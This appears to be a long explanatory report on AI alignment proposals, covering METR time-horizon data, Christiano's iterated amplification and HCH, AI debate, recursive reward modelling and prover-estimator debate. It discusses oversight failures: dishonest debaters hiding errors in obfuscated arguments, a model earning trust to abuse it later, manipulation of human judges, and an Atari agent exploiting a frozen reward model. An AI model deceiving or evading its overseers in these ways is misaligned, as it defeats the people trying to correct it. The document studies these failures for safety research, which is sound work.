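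The research group METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March cut some recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. Even with these revisions, progress had sped up without an obvious break.

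METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR could report only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If a model made a large jump today, METR's chart might not show it. The series supports gradual progress up to early 2026 but can't show whether progress has stayed gradual since.

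Individual benchmarks look much more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 ("ARC-AGI-3"), the best AI score was about half a percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, as the foundation reported in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3". Astra got that score with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. It scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, so the size of the jump depends partly on software outside the model.

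In the 2021 exchange, Christiano said AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 scores count against that. He could reply that the benchmark was new in March and that developers improve quickly on problems they have only just started to work on. The scores also look smoother if we treat each one as a chance of success and plot the odds, which roughly tripled every month, both from March to July and from July to September. But that trend rests on three data points and a scale chosen after the fact, and it would not have helped anyone in March predict when AI would be able to solve the puzzles.

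Investment has followed Christiano's picture better. When he described companies putting trillions of dollars into AI and probably earning trillions from it, Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Tom's Hardware (2026), in "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026", reported that the four companies planned to raise capital spending 77% from the previous year's $410 billion. Much of this pays for data centres, so it isn't the research spending Christiano had in mind, but the two years total more than $1.1 trillion. The increase is steep, but much smaller than the leap Christiano said would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view. Revenue is much further from the trillions he described. The Business Times (August 2026), in "ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO", put the company's annual rate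 at a small fraction of a trillion dollars.

World output has not yet accelerated in the way Christiano's test requires. It is over $100 trillion a year, so even $725 billion is less than 1% of it. Output has kept growing at roughly 3% a year, while doubling in four years would require 19% a year. Christiano also thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and that hasn't happened either. Both men expected ordinary growth at this stage, so it is weak evidence about which of them was right.

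The test is harder to pass if powerful AI comes soon. Suppose world output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, and the first one-year doubling begins at the start of 2029. For a four-year doubling to finish by then, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If superintelligence arrives that early, Christiano's prediction will probably fail, even if each AI system along the way is only slightly better than the one before.

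## How does iterated amplification work?

In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI model, and the model then learns to give the same answers by itself. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved model and can now answer harder questions. The scheme grew out of Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents.

### Approval-directed agents and ALBA

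Christiano calls his example agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh. If Arthur has to reply to a supplier who has raised prices, it sends the email it expects Hugh to rate most highly. A machine with the goal of cutting costs would lie in the email if that cut costs the most, whereas Arthur would lie only if it expected Hugh to approve.

Arthur can still make long-term plans if Hugh wants that now, but it changes course if Hugh changes his mind. It doesn't do something Hugh opposes today because it expects him to be glad of it in ten years. Christiano calls an AI *corrigible* if it leaves people in a position to correct it. He hoped this would be easier to achieve than a full understanding of human values. As Chi Nguyen explains in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an overview that includes Christiano's comments, an AI need not understand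 people very well to predict that they would object to being killed or deceived.

Christiano's aim was *intent alignment*, which means the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. If someone asks an AI to paint a wall and it tries to use the colour they want, it is intent-aligned even if it guesses the wrong colour or paints badly. In his comments on Nguyen's overview, he says he meant iterated amplification to prevent catastrophes that an AI causes intentionally, not those it causes by mistake.

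Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a way to overcome the limits of Hugh's judgement. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. Arthur already predicts how Hugh would rate an action if asked, so the original design needs only a small change to let Hugh consult Arthur before answering. The process can continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limits how capable the agent is.

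In ALBA, a human called Hugh trains the first agent himself. He and many copies of that agent then form a slow but more capable team, which trains the second agent, and the process repeats with each new agent. Christiano hoped that each agent would be aligned because it learned from an aligned overseer.

*ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?* calls the proposal good in practice but argues that alignment has no meaning separate from capacity. A reward function might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few strange ones people have thought of. But a more capable agent could create circumstances that nobody had considered when choosing the function. Christiano can reply that an agent may still be trying to help in such circumstances, but it would need to find out what its operator wanted there, and the operator might not know.

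### The training loop

*Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a post that Christiano wrote in 2016 and later republished, illustrates one half of the loop with an example. A person asks a model whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and the model can't answer. The person then asks it how to measure solubility, how much salt will dissolve in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar will (2 kilograms). From these answers, the person works out that sugar is about six times as soluble, which the model could not have worked out alone.

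Christiano and colleagues made this into a training procedure. They write H for the human expert, X for the current model, and Amplify^H(X) for the expert working with several copies of the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. H reads a question and writes a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H reads the answer and writes the next sub-question, up to a fixed number.
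3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. A training algorithm adjusts X so that it gives the same answer when it sees only the original question.
5. H takes a new question and starts again, with copies of the improved X.

The first three steps are *amplification*, which makes the overseer more capable. The fourth is *distillation*, which produces a faster model that does what the amplified overseer did.

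At first X gives random answers, which don't help H. But H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X to answer, and X learns to copy those answers too. In practice the steps run in parallel, so X is always learning to copy answers slightly better than its own, and those answers improve as X does.

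The distilled model answers a question directly, without working through the sub-questions, and may have learned a completely different way of reaching the answer. This matters because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

The developers can also distil with rewards. The amplified overseer scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Christiano told Nguyen that he preferred this approach, in which the model maximises its overseer's approval. The finished model is an approval-directed agent like Arthur, but its overseer is a person working with many AI systems, because an unaided person would not understand what the model was doing.

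In his October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano compared his scheme to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. One part of that program learns to guess good moves without searching ahead. To choose a move, the program runs a 1,600-step search guided by those guesses, then trains the guessing part to predict what the search will choose. Better guesses improve the search, which provides better moves to learn from.

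In this comparison, the search corresponds to the person with many copies of the model. But a game of Go always ends with a winner, and that result shows whether the program's guesses and search have gone wrong together. Iterated amplification has no such external result. A reply below the post concedes that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable, and says this partly motivated the later experiments.

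### Five rounds with three sub-questions

The 300-page design for a chemical plant's control system is too much for one overseer to check. Suppose H always asks three sub-questions, and X begins as a perfect copy of H working alone. In the first round, H splits the question into three parts, asks a copy of X to answer each one, and combines the results. The answer therefore takes the work of H and three copies of H. Distillation produces a new X that can do the work of all four.

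In the second round, each of the three copies is worth four consultations, so the total is 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. After n rounds it is

T(n) = 1 + 3·T(n − 1), with T(0) = 1, which gives T(n) = (3^(n+1) − 1)/2

The totals for the first five rounds are 4, 13, 40, 121 and 364, so the fifth model approximates a tree of 364 consultations. The 243 at the bottom of the tree answer a question directly, and the other 121 split a question and combine the results.

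In every round, H does one consultation's worth of work for each training question and asks the model three questions, so H never has to work through the whole tree. Ten rounds would approximate a tree of 88,573 consultations, and twenty rounds would approximate one of more than five billion. H's work grows linearly with the number of rounds, while the tree grows exponentially.

If the 243 consultations at the bottom shared the design equally, each would cover about a page and a quarter. A person can easily check that much but might still miss the dangerous valve, because page 212 looks fine by itself, and so does page 40, the page that makes the dangerous combination of pressures possible. To find the fault, H could ask what pressures each valve might face, what pressures each can withstand, and whether any valve falls short. H can ask these questions without having read the design, but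 has to think of asking about pressure.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives a similar example about protecting a computer network. A person could ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two kinds of attack might interact. The third question is the hardest because its answer depends on details of the other two.

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve a large problem by splitting it into parts small enough to solve separately. A tree of 364 consultations helps only if H can find useful splits at every level, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee.

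### HCH, the idealised limit

If the rounds continued forever and every copy were perfect, the tree would have no bottom. Christiano called this idealised system HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine:

HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can ask HCH any question

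Nobody could build HCH, because it would have to simulate Hugh using HCH, and so on without end. It is useful because it shows where the training loop is heading. More rounds of the same amplification would not solve a problem that HCH couldn't solve even with unlimited copies of Hugh. And if HCH couldn't be trusted, neither could a model that imitated it well.

The definition does not always determine a single answer. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer, no copy of Hugh does any work, and any answer satisfies the definition. A commenter imagined a worse case, in which the machine answers every question with a message that persuades Hugh to give the same message as his own answer. Christiano agreed that the definition can have several solutions and said that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. The problem disappears if Hugh asks only questions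 simpler than the one he received and answers the simplest himself, because every chain of questions then ends.

Christiano hoped that HCH would be both powerful and corrigible. The case for corrigibility is that the tree contains only a person's own reasoning, divided in ways the person understands and approves of. This argument is encouraging but not conclusive, since well-meaning people can form an organisation that does things none of them would have chosen.

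The case that amplification can make a system powerful is more speculative. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano asks whether copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for only one day, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. It may be impossible for any one copy to learn the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who would have to write correct sentences about something none of them understood, which Christiano thought sounded hard.

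He was still fairly optimistic about it. In an online discussion, someone asked him what ten levels could achieve if each person had a day and could ask ten questions. He thought this was roughly enough, depending on the person, to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could refer one another to earlier work. He added that most people were less optimistic. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, so distillation has to reduce that work enough to make the approach practical.

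### The experiments of October 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop would work when nobody gave the model correct answers to the hard questions. They used five problems with known solutions so they could check the results, and replaced the human expert with a program that split the questions by fixed rules.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
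|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle? | Ask where half the repeats take it, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on earlier ones? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
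| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

A real expert's time would be expensive, so the researchers tried to call the program as rarely as possible. They trained a second model, H′, to imitate how the program chose sub-questions and combined answers. H′ then worked with X to answer many more questions, and X learned from those answers. H′ could learn from relatively few examples because it only had to split questions and combine answers. But it had to keep learning because X's answers kept changing.

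Permutation powering shows how the loop uses easier cases to solve harder ones. To find where an item goes after 63 repeats of a shuffle, the program uses X to find where 31 repeats take it, uses X again for another 31 repeats from the new position, and looks up one more step. For two or three repeats, the program can look up each step without help from X. Once X has learned those cases, the program and X together can handle four to seven repeats, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Without X, the program would need 63 look-ups, but the trained X gives the answer at once.

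X was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was learning to imitate. At each new depth, the amplified system was also slightly less accurate than X had been at the previous depth, because it needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own. The errors stayed small enough for learning to continue.

The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, where the model learns directly from correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, taking somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. But supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification made only the 6,000 to 24,000 calls in the table. OpenAI described the aim as matching supervised learning with less information rather than surpassing it.

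That is good evidence that the loop can remain stable without an external measure of success. The reduction in examples is less impressive than it looks from the figures, because the system received correct answers to the most basic questions and the researchers had already written perfect rules for splitting each problem, which nobody has for the chemical plant.

No people took part in the experiments, so they don't show whether people can split real problems usefully or whether a model could learn to imitate the untidy ways people do it. The researchers also chose a range of questions that already covered every sub-question the program would ask. In real use, the designer would have to arrange this. They distilled only by imitation, although they expected many important applications to use rewards. Because the models only answered puzzles, the experiments could not test whether a well-intentioned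 model would stay well-intentioned from one round to the next.

Christiano and his co-authors expected the method to work on real problems partly because the way a task is split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the amplified system. Improvements of 10% would compound to more than a tenfold gain after 25 rounds if distillation lost nothing.

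### Why the overseer must stay ahead

Distillation loses some ability. In Nguyen's overview, a model of ability x becomes part of a team of ability x + a, and distillation then produces a new model of ability x + a − d. The scheme makes progress only if a is larger than d.

For oversight, the new model must be no more capable than the team that judges it, so d must not be negative. Suppose the current model has an ability of 100 on some scale, the team reaches 110, and the new model reaches 106. The team can judge the new model's work, and copies of that model can then help H reach perhaps 116.

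Suppose the training run produces a model with an ability of 130. Like the overseer of the chemical plant, the team can no longer judge the model's work. The problem also carries over to the next model, because copies of the faulty one help oversee it.

If X learns by imitation, it is unlikely to overshoot like this, because it copies answers the team wrote. Rewards make overshooting easier, because training can find answers that score higher than anything the team would have written. So the safety of reward-based distillation, which Christiano prefers, depends heavily on how good the overseer is.

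Greater general ability might not be enough. An overseer also has to know why the model chose an answer, since a model could do good work to gain trust that it later abused. Christiano therefore wanted the team to be *ascription universal*, which roughly means that whenever the team disagrees with a system that uses less computation, the team's beliefs are better. The overseer would then know everything relevant that the model knew. This is a demanding requirement, because many copies of a weaker model would have to understand a stronger one at least as well as it understood itself.

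Critics have doubted that distillation can be both safe and competitive, meaning that a safe system performs nearly as well as an unsafe one and costs little more. In the discussion below *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one commenter suggested that making distillation safe was the hardest part of the approach, and gave OpenAI only a 5% chance of being able to build a safe system of this kind in at most twice the time an unsafe one would take. Christiano, by contrast, had written in 2017 that the basic strategy had perhaps as much as a 50% chance of eventually being able to produce harmless agents as good as the best ones trained with rewards.

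The overseer has to stay ahead of the system at each step of training, whatever the pace of AI in the world. Nguyen wrote in an early draft of the overview that the iterations might take anything from seconds to millennia. Christiano corrected this, explaining that they happen alongside ordinary training and take exactly as long. All five rounds of the example could therefore happen in one week, inside one company. Christiano hoped that developers would use the method every time they trained a system with deep learning.

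### Where amplification can stall

Christiano wanted to know which systems the loop could reach from a given starting point. In *Capability amplification*, a *policy* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as a question-answering model. One policy is *reachable* from another if a chain of policies connects them, each no better than the amplified version of the one before. An *obstruction* divides the possible policies into a lower group and an upper group, where no policy in the lower group can match any policy in the upper group, even with amplification. If developers start with a policy in the lower group, repeated amplification can't produce one in the upper group.

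He gives an artificial example in which a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of digits. The only way to discover what the rule assigns to a string is to read the string to the person at one digit per second. If each copy of the person works for eight hours, it can hear at most 28,800 digits, so the system can never learn what the rule assigns to a string of 28,801 digits, no matter how many copies work on it.

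Missing information doesn't matter if it really is random. If it concerns human values, Christiano thought the result would be tolerable, because an agent could still understand that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control of their machines and keep up with competitors. It could learn the rest later. He worried more about missing information that would help an agent act effectively, because an agent without it might lose to one that had it.

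A more general obstacle is that amplification requires a reasoner with a minimum level of competence. Christiano suspected that at least some people are above this "universality threshold" and could solve any relevant problem with enough time and copies of themselves. A weaker reasoner might never be able to do this, because its copies couldn't split hard problems well or recognise a good answer.

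An invented example shows how sharp the threshold could be. Suppose each round of amplification increases a system's ability by 10%, and each distillation then lowers it by 5 points. The two effects cancel out at an ability of 50. A system that starts at 51 rises to 51.1 after one round and almost 100 after 41 rounds. One that starts at 49 falls to 48.9 after one round and is close to zero after 41. A sensible developer would stop and keep the original model, so the scheme would stall at 49 instead of collapsing.

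Iterated amplification has a discontinuity, because a small difference at the start completely changes the eventual result, even though the successful system improves smoothly throughout. Developers therefore can't assume gradual improvement from one round to the next, even in a training run designed to produce it.

In 2016 Christiano thought capability amplification looked less tractable than the other problems he had outlined, and he recommended it to philosophers over machine learning researchers. He acknowledged that it might be the original alignment problem in another form. Yudkowsky's overall objection, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, was that he could not see any consistent way to fill in the details that made the whole scheme work.

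### Reliability and security amplification

A larger tree also has more consultations that can fail. Suppose each of the 364 consultations has an independent 1% chance of failure, and a single failure spoils the final answer. The chance that none of them fails is 0.99^364, or about 2.6%.

*Reliability amplification* reduces this risk by giving the same sub-question to several copies and comparing their answers. If three copies vote, a consultation fails only when at least two of them do, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance that all 364 consultations succeed rises to about 90%. The extra copies require more computation, and Nguyen notes that this would probably slow the growth in capability.

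Voting doesn't help if the same input makes every copy fail. An image classifier may be right 99% of the time and still confidently mislabel certain pictures that look easy to a person. Another AI might search for such inputs, or a model might come across them by accident.

*Security amplification* is meant to remove the danger by showing each copy very little information. Suppose someone asks a system with internet access why the Roman Empire was so successful. The copy at the top sees only the question and short answers from the level below, and each copy at the bottom looks up one small fact. Christiano hoped that only rare, complicated inputs would make a model behave incorrigibly.

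Christiano intended his leading proposal, *meta-execution*, to increase both capability and security. It builds on a scheme in which copies of an AI store information in a shared memory and send one another references to it, so they can work on a large document without any one copy reading all of it. But the smaller the pieces each copy sees, the harder it is to notice a fault that depends on how the pieces fit together.

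## How do debate and AI-assisted evaluation work?

In debate, two copies of an AI model argue in front of a person, and training rewards whichever copy the person thinks won. In AI-assisted evaluation, the person scores the model's work directly, with help from other models that have learned easier parts of the job. Like amplification, both methods are meant to help a person who can't judge the work alone.

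### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game with these steps:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so training makes each debater better at beating the other.

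After training, developers can stop at the second step and simply use the answer.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

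A debate follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument. In the debate over whether to vacation in Bali or Alaska, for example, the judge hears nothing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The result is informative only if both debaters chose their best arguments. Similarly, an amateur Go player can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score when the game ends.

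In the chemical plant example, Alice says the design is safe, and Bob says the valve on page 212 will fail. Alice answers that the pressure never gets high enough to cause that. Bob then quotes page 40, and the overseer only has to compare two numbers instead of reading 300 pages.

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks a single proposed answer can solve the problems in a class called NP. The same judge could solve every problem in PSPACE, a class widely believed to be much larger, by watching ideal play between debaters with unlimited computing power.

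### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy and training should teach the models to use it. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

Their best illustration is a game they played informally on a website. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge doesn't, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. Bob needs another lie to cover the first, and each lie commits him to more claims about pixels that Alice could reveal. The honest player usually won.

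The rules help honest debaters in two ways. Outside such experiments, nobody assigns a debater the false side, so both can argue for the truth. A debater also wins by refuting any one of the opponent's points, even if the others stand. Once Alice has shown that one of Bob's arguments is misleading, the judge has to rule for her against instinct, since the judge may still find another of his arguments moving and convincing.

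A debater may also argue that the question is too hard to settle. The judge should reward this argument only if the debater can defend it, since otherwise a debater could win every debate by claiming that nobody can know the answer.

### The experiment with six pixels

The paper's main experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels of its strokes. An honest debater and a liar saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

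| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar may change the claimed digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar commits to a digit in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the bottom row. In that row, the judge compared only the two digits that the debaters claimed, whereas the judge without a debate had to choose among ten. The middle row is the closer comparison, and debate added 11.5 and 15 percentage points there. The bottom row was still a demanding test, because the liar could try all nine wrong digits on each image and won if any of them fooled the judge.

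Commitment matters so much because a liar who can change the story only needs to confuse the judge. The order of play also mattered. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when the liar went first, but only 51.0% when the liar went second and had the last move.

The researchers used a search program, rather than trained debaters, to choose the pixels. It tried 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore tested whether honesty wins under strong play, but not whether training would produce such play. The debaters also could not lie about a pixel, so the judge could trust every piece of evidence, whereas a debater who argues in words can misquote, exaggerate or be vague.

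### A weak judge and two equal debaters

Amplification needs small steps in training, because the overseer's team has to remain more capable than each new model. Debate can work with debaters who are far more capable than the judge, but the two debaters need to be about equally capable. If one is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other can't refute.

Debaters are easy to match in ability because a model can argue against a copy of itself. If training produces a model ten times as capable as its developers intended, its opponent is ten times as capable too. Debate therefore depends less than amplification does on small steps, and so less on gradual progress, to the extent that gradual progress keeps the steps small.

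Irving and colleagues argue that if the judge is good enough, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, but they don't know whether people are good enough judges. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so one debater might open with a popular falsehood that the other can't persuade the judge to reject. They suggest using several judges, selecting better ones or training them.

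A sudden jump in capability could also produce a debater that manipulates the judge into doing something dangerous. "AI safety via debate" proposes keeping statements short, so that manipulation takes several turns and the opponent has time to point it out. It suggests the scheme would be safer if debaters stayed honest throughout training, and if debate could also correct a debater who suddenly stopped being honest. If only the first condition holds, one large change in behaviour could defeat the scheme. Early attempts at manipulation might be detectable, unless the first success lets the AI escape human control.

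The paper makes no forecast about takeoff. It comes closest to the subject in a remark on what to do if debate makes models weaker. It argues that waiting for strong models trained by debate would still secure most of the benefits of AI if the delay is acceptable, which depends on how close the competition is.

### How the two methods converged

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In amplification, a model asks sub-questions. If developers train that model to expose inconsistencies in the answers, it becomes an opponent and amplification starts to look like debate. Debate moves towards amplification if developers train the debaters on statements written by people. Through changes like these, work on the two methods could converge, as Christiano described to Wiblin and Harris in 2019, without anyone abandoning the original idea.

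Until developers make those changes, the methods differ in who has to think of the right question. In amplification, the overseer has to think to ask about pressure at the chemical plant, whereas in debate Bob has a reason to find the valve himself. Debate can also be much shorter. If a person can compare two holiday destinations at a time, an amplification tree needs ten levels of comparisons to find the best of 1,024. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so two statements are enough.

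### Recursive reward modelling

The best-developed proposal for AI-assisted evaluation came from DeepMind in November 2018, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues). It starts from a *reward model*, which learns to predict a person's scores and then supplies the training signal, so the person doesn't have to score everything the AI does. In *recursive reward modelling*, a person trains a first AI this way, uses it to help evaluate a second, uses the second to help evaluate a third, and so on.

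One of their examples is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing a whole novel for every training score would take a person far too long, so other models summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. The person uses these reports to score the novel. Each of the helper models' tasks is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it. The helper models are also trained on human scores.

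The method assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, but they expect it to hold if the person also asks for an explanation.

The helpers' reports must also cover everything that matters. If one helper checks the plant's valves and another checks its pipes, but nobody checks how pressures combine, training can push that part of the design in any direction. One suggestion is to have one AI propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for omissions, which makes the process somewhat adversarial, as in debate.

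Vika (2018) announced the paper on recursive reward modelling in *New safety research agenda*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether it was a subset of Christiano's agenda. The paper describes recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses rewards instead of imitation. The person judges results and does not need to show the model how to reason.

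Leike and colleagues do not discuss how fast AI will progress. They require each helper's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate, but don't say by how much. Because this condition applies to tasks, it does not require each model to be only slightly more capable than the last. In practice, they say, it may be better to train all the models together, and these could even be copies of one model. The model that summarises the novel could then be as capable as the one that wrote it. They also count it as an advantage that developers can use a more capable AI in the same arrangement.

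Their own evidence gives some reason for caution about that. In an earlier Atari experiment, which they reproduce, researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new AI from scratch. The reward model's scores kept rising while the AI's real game scores collapsed, because the AI had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The suggested remedy is to keep collecting human feedback while the AI learns. The pace that matters here is how fast the AI learns compared with how fast new feedback arrives during training.

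The paper also leaves open whether small mistakes by one helper cause larger mistakes in the next model. If the mistakes stay small, a person could show that each model is aligned if its helper is, and from that argue that the whole series is aligned.

### Arguments too long to check

At OpenAI, Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They published their account, *Debate update*, in December 2020.

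Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the fix is to save a copy of the debater when it makes each statement and let the opponent question that copy, whose answers can't depend on later arguments. In the human experiments, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer instead.

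They found no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into many steps so that both sides know there is a mistake, but neither knows where it is.

In a simple version that uses logic, Bob defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false otherwise. Exactly one is therefore false, but Bob doesn't know which. He can divide each assertion again in a similar way. After ten rounds he has 1,024 assertions, one of them false, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

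Alice can reply only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, convincing arguments of this kind could be constructed for every physics question they were studying. The honest arguments were also long. Some contained around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim before siding with the honest debater.

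This is a serious problem for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and others had warned years earlier that playing optimally might require too much computation. The experiments then showed that people could readily create such situations in ordinary language.

Amplification has the same weakness. Someone can divide a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, and the tree may look just like a good one until a person unpacks all of it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small compared with the computation used in training, or if it would take many mistakes to make it wrong. They believed many important decisions could not be justified by arguments like that.

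The problem probably gets worse as the capability gap widens. An expert may reach a conclusion quickly by using concepts that took years to learn, but an argument for a layperson has to do without them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version a person can judge may be far too long to write out even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Mistakes are also easier to hide in a longer argument. So the judge's weakness still matters when the debaters are equally capable, contrary to the hope expressed in the 2018 paper.

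### Prover-estimator debate

The original theory assumed that an honest debater could carry out an impossibly long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of work. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which gives up the main attraction of debate.

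*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores the short debate by giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges at the last level. Alice gains more the further off Bob's probability was, but loses if she named the wrong direction.

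Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, he is wrong by about 1 point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by obfuscating, and Bob never has to find the mistake. Similarly, when reviewing code, Bob could say that a program has had too little testing without finding the bug, and leave Alice to supply better tests.

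Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument by doubting every part of it. So the protocol works only for arguments that are *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ·ε

and a stable argument is one with a small ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most of them did. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim. If a plant is safe only if each of 1,000 valves holds, ρ is 1,000, and a doubt of 0.1% about each valve could be enough to sink the argument. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't tell them from obfuscated ones.

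Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can compete with Alice using comparable computing effort. But their bound on his effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to divide her argument into very few parts at a time. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice also shrinks with depth. With d levels it is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is only 1/4,096 for five levels and a ρ of 4. These are worst-case guarantees and results may be better in practice, but training could easily miss a signal that small.

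In the paper's first version, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected it, and were added as authors on the revised version of July 2026. The result that an AI trained this way will almost always answer correctly also assumes that the AI can answer every subclaim it makes and that training reaches an equilibrium of the game.

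## Which design choices depended on gradual progress?

Christiano wanted his methods to work whether takeoff was gradual or abrupt. Commenting on his 2018 companion post on fast takeoff, a reader argued that a gradual takeoff might be more dangerous because safe AI systems would have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. Christiano, who appears to have written the reply, agreed that neither kind is strictly easier, since some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. He expected the real world to be messier than either scenario and doubted that a plan tailored to one of them would work in practice. He had more hope for plans that worked in several simple scenarios.

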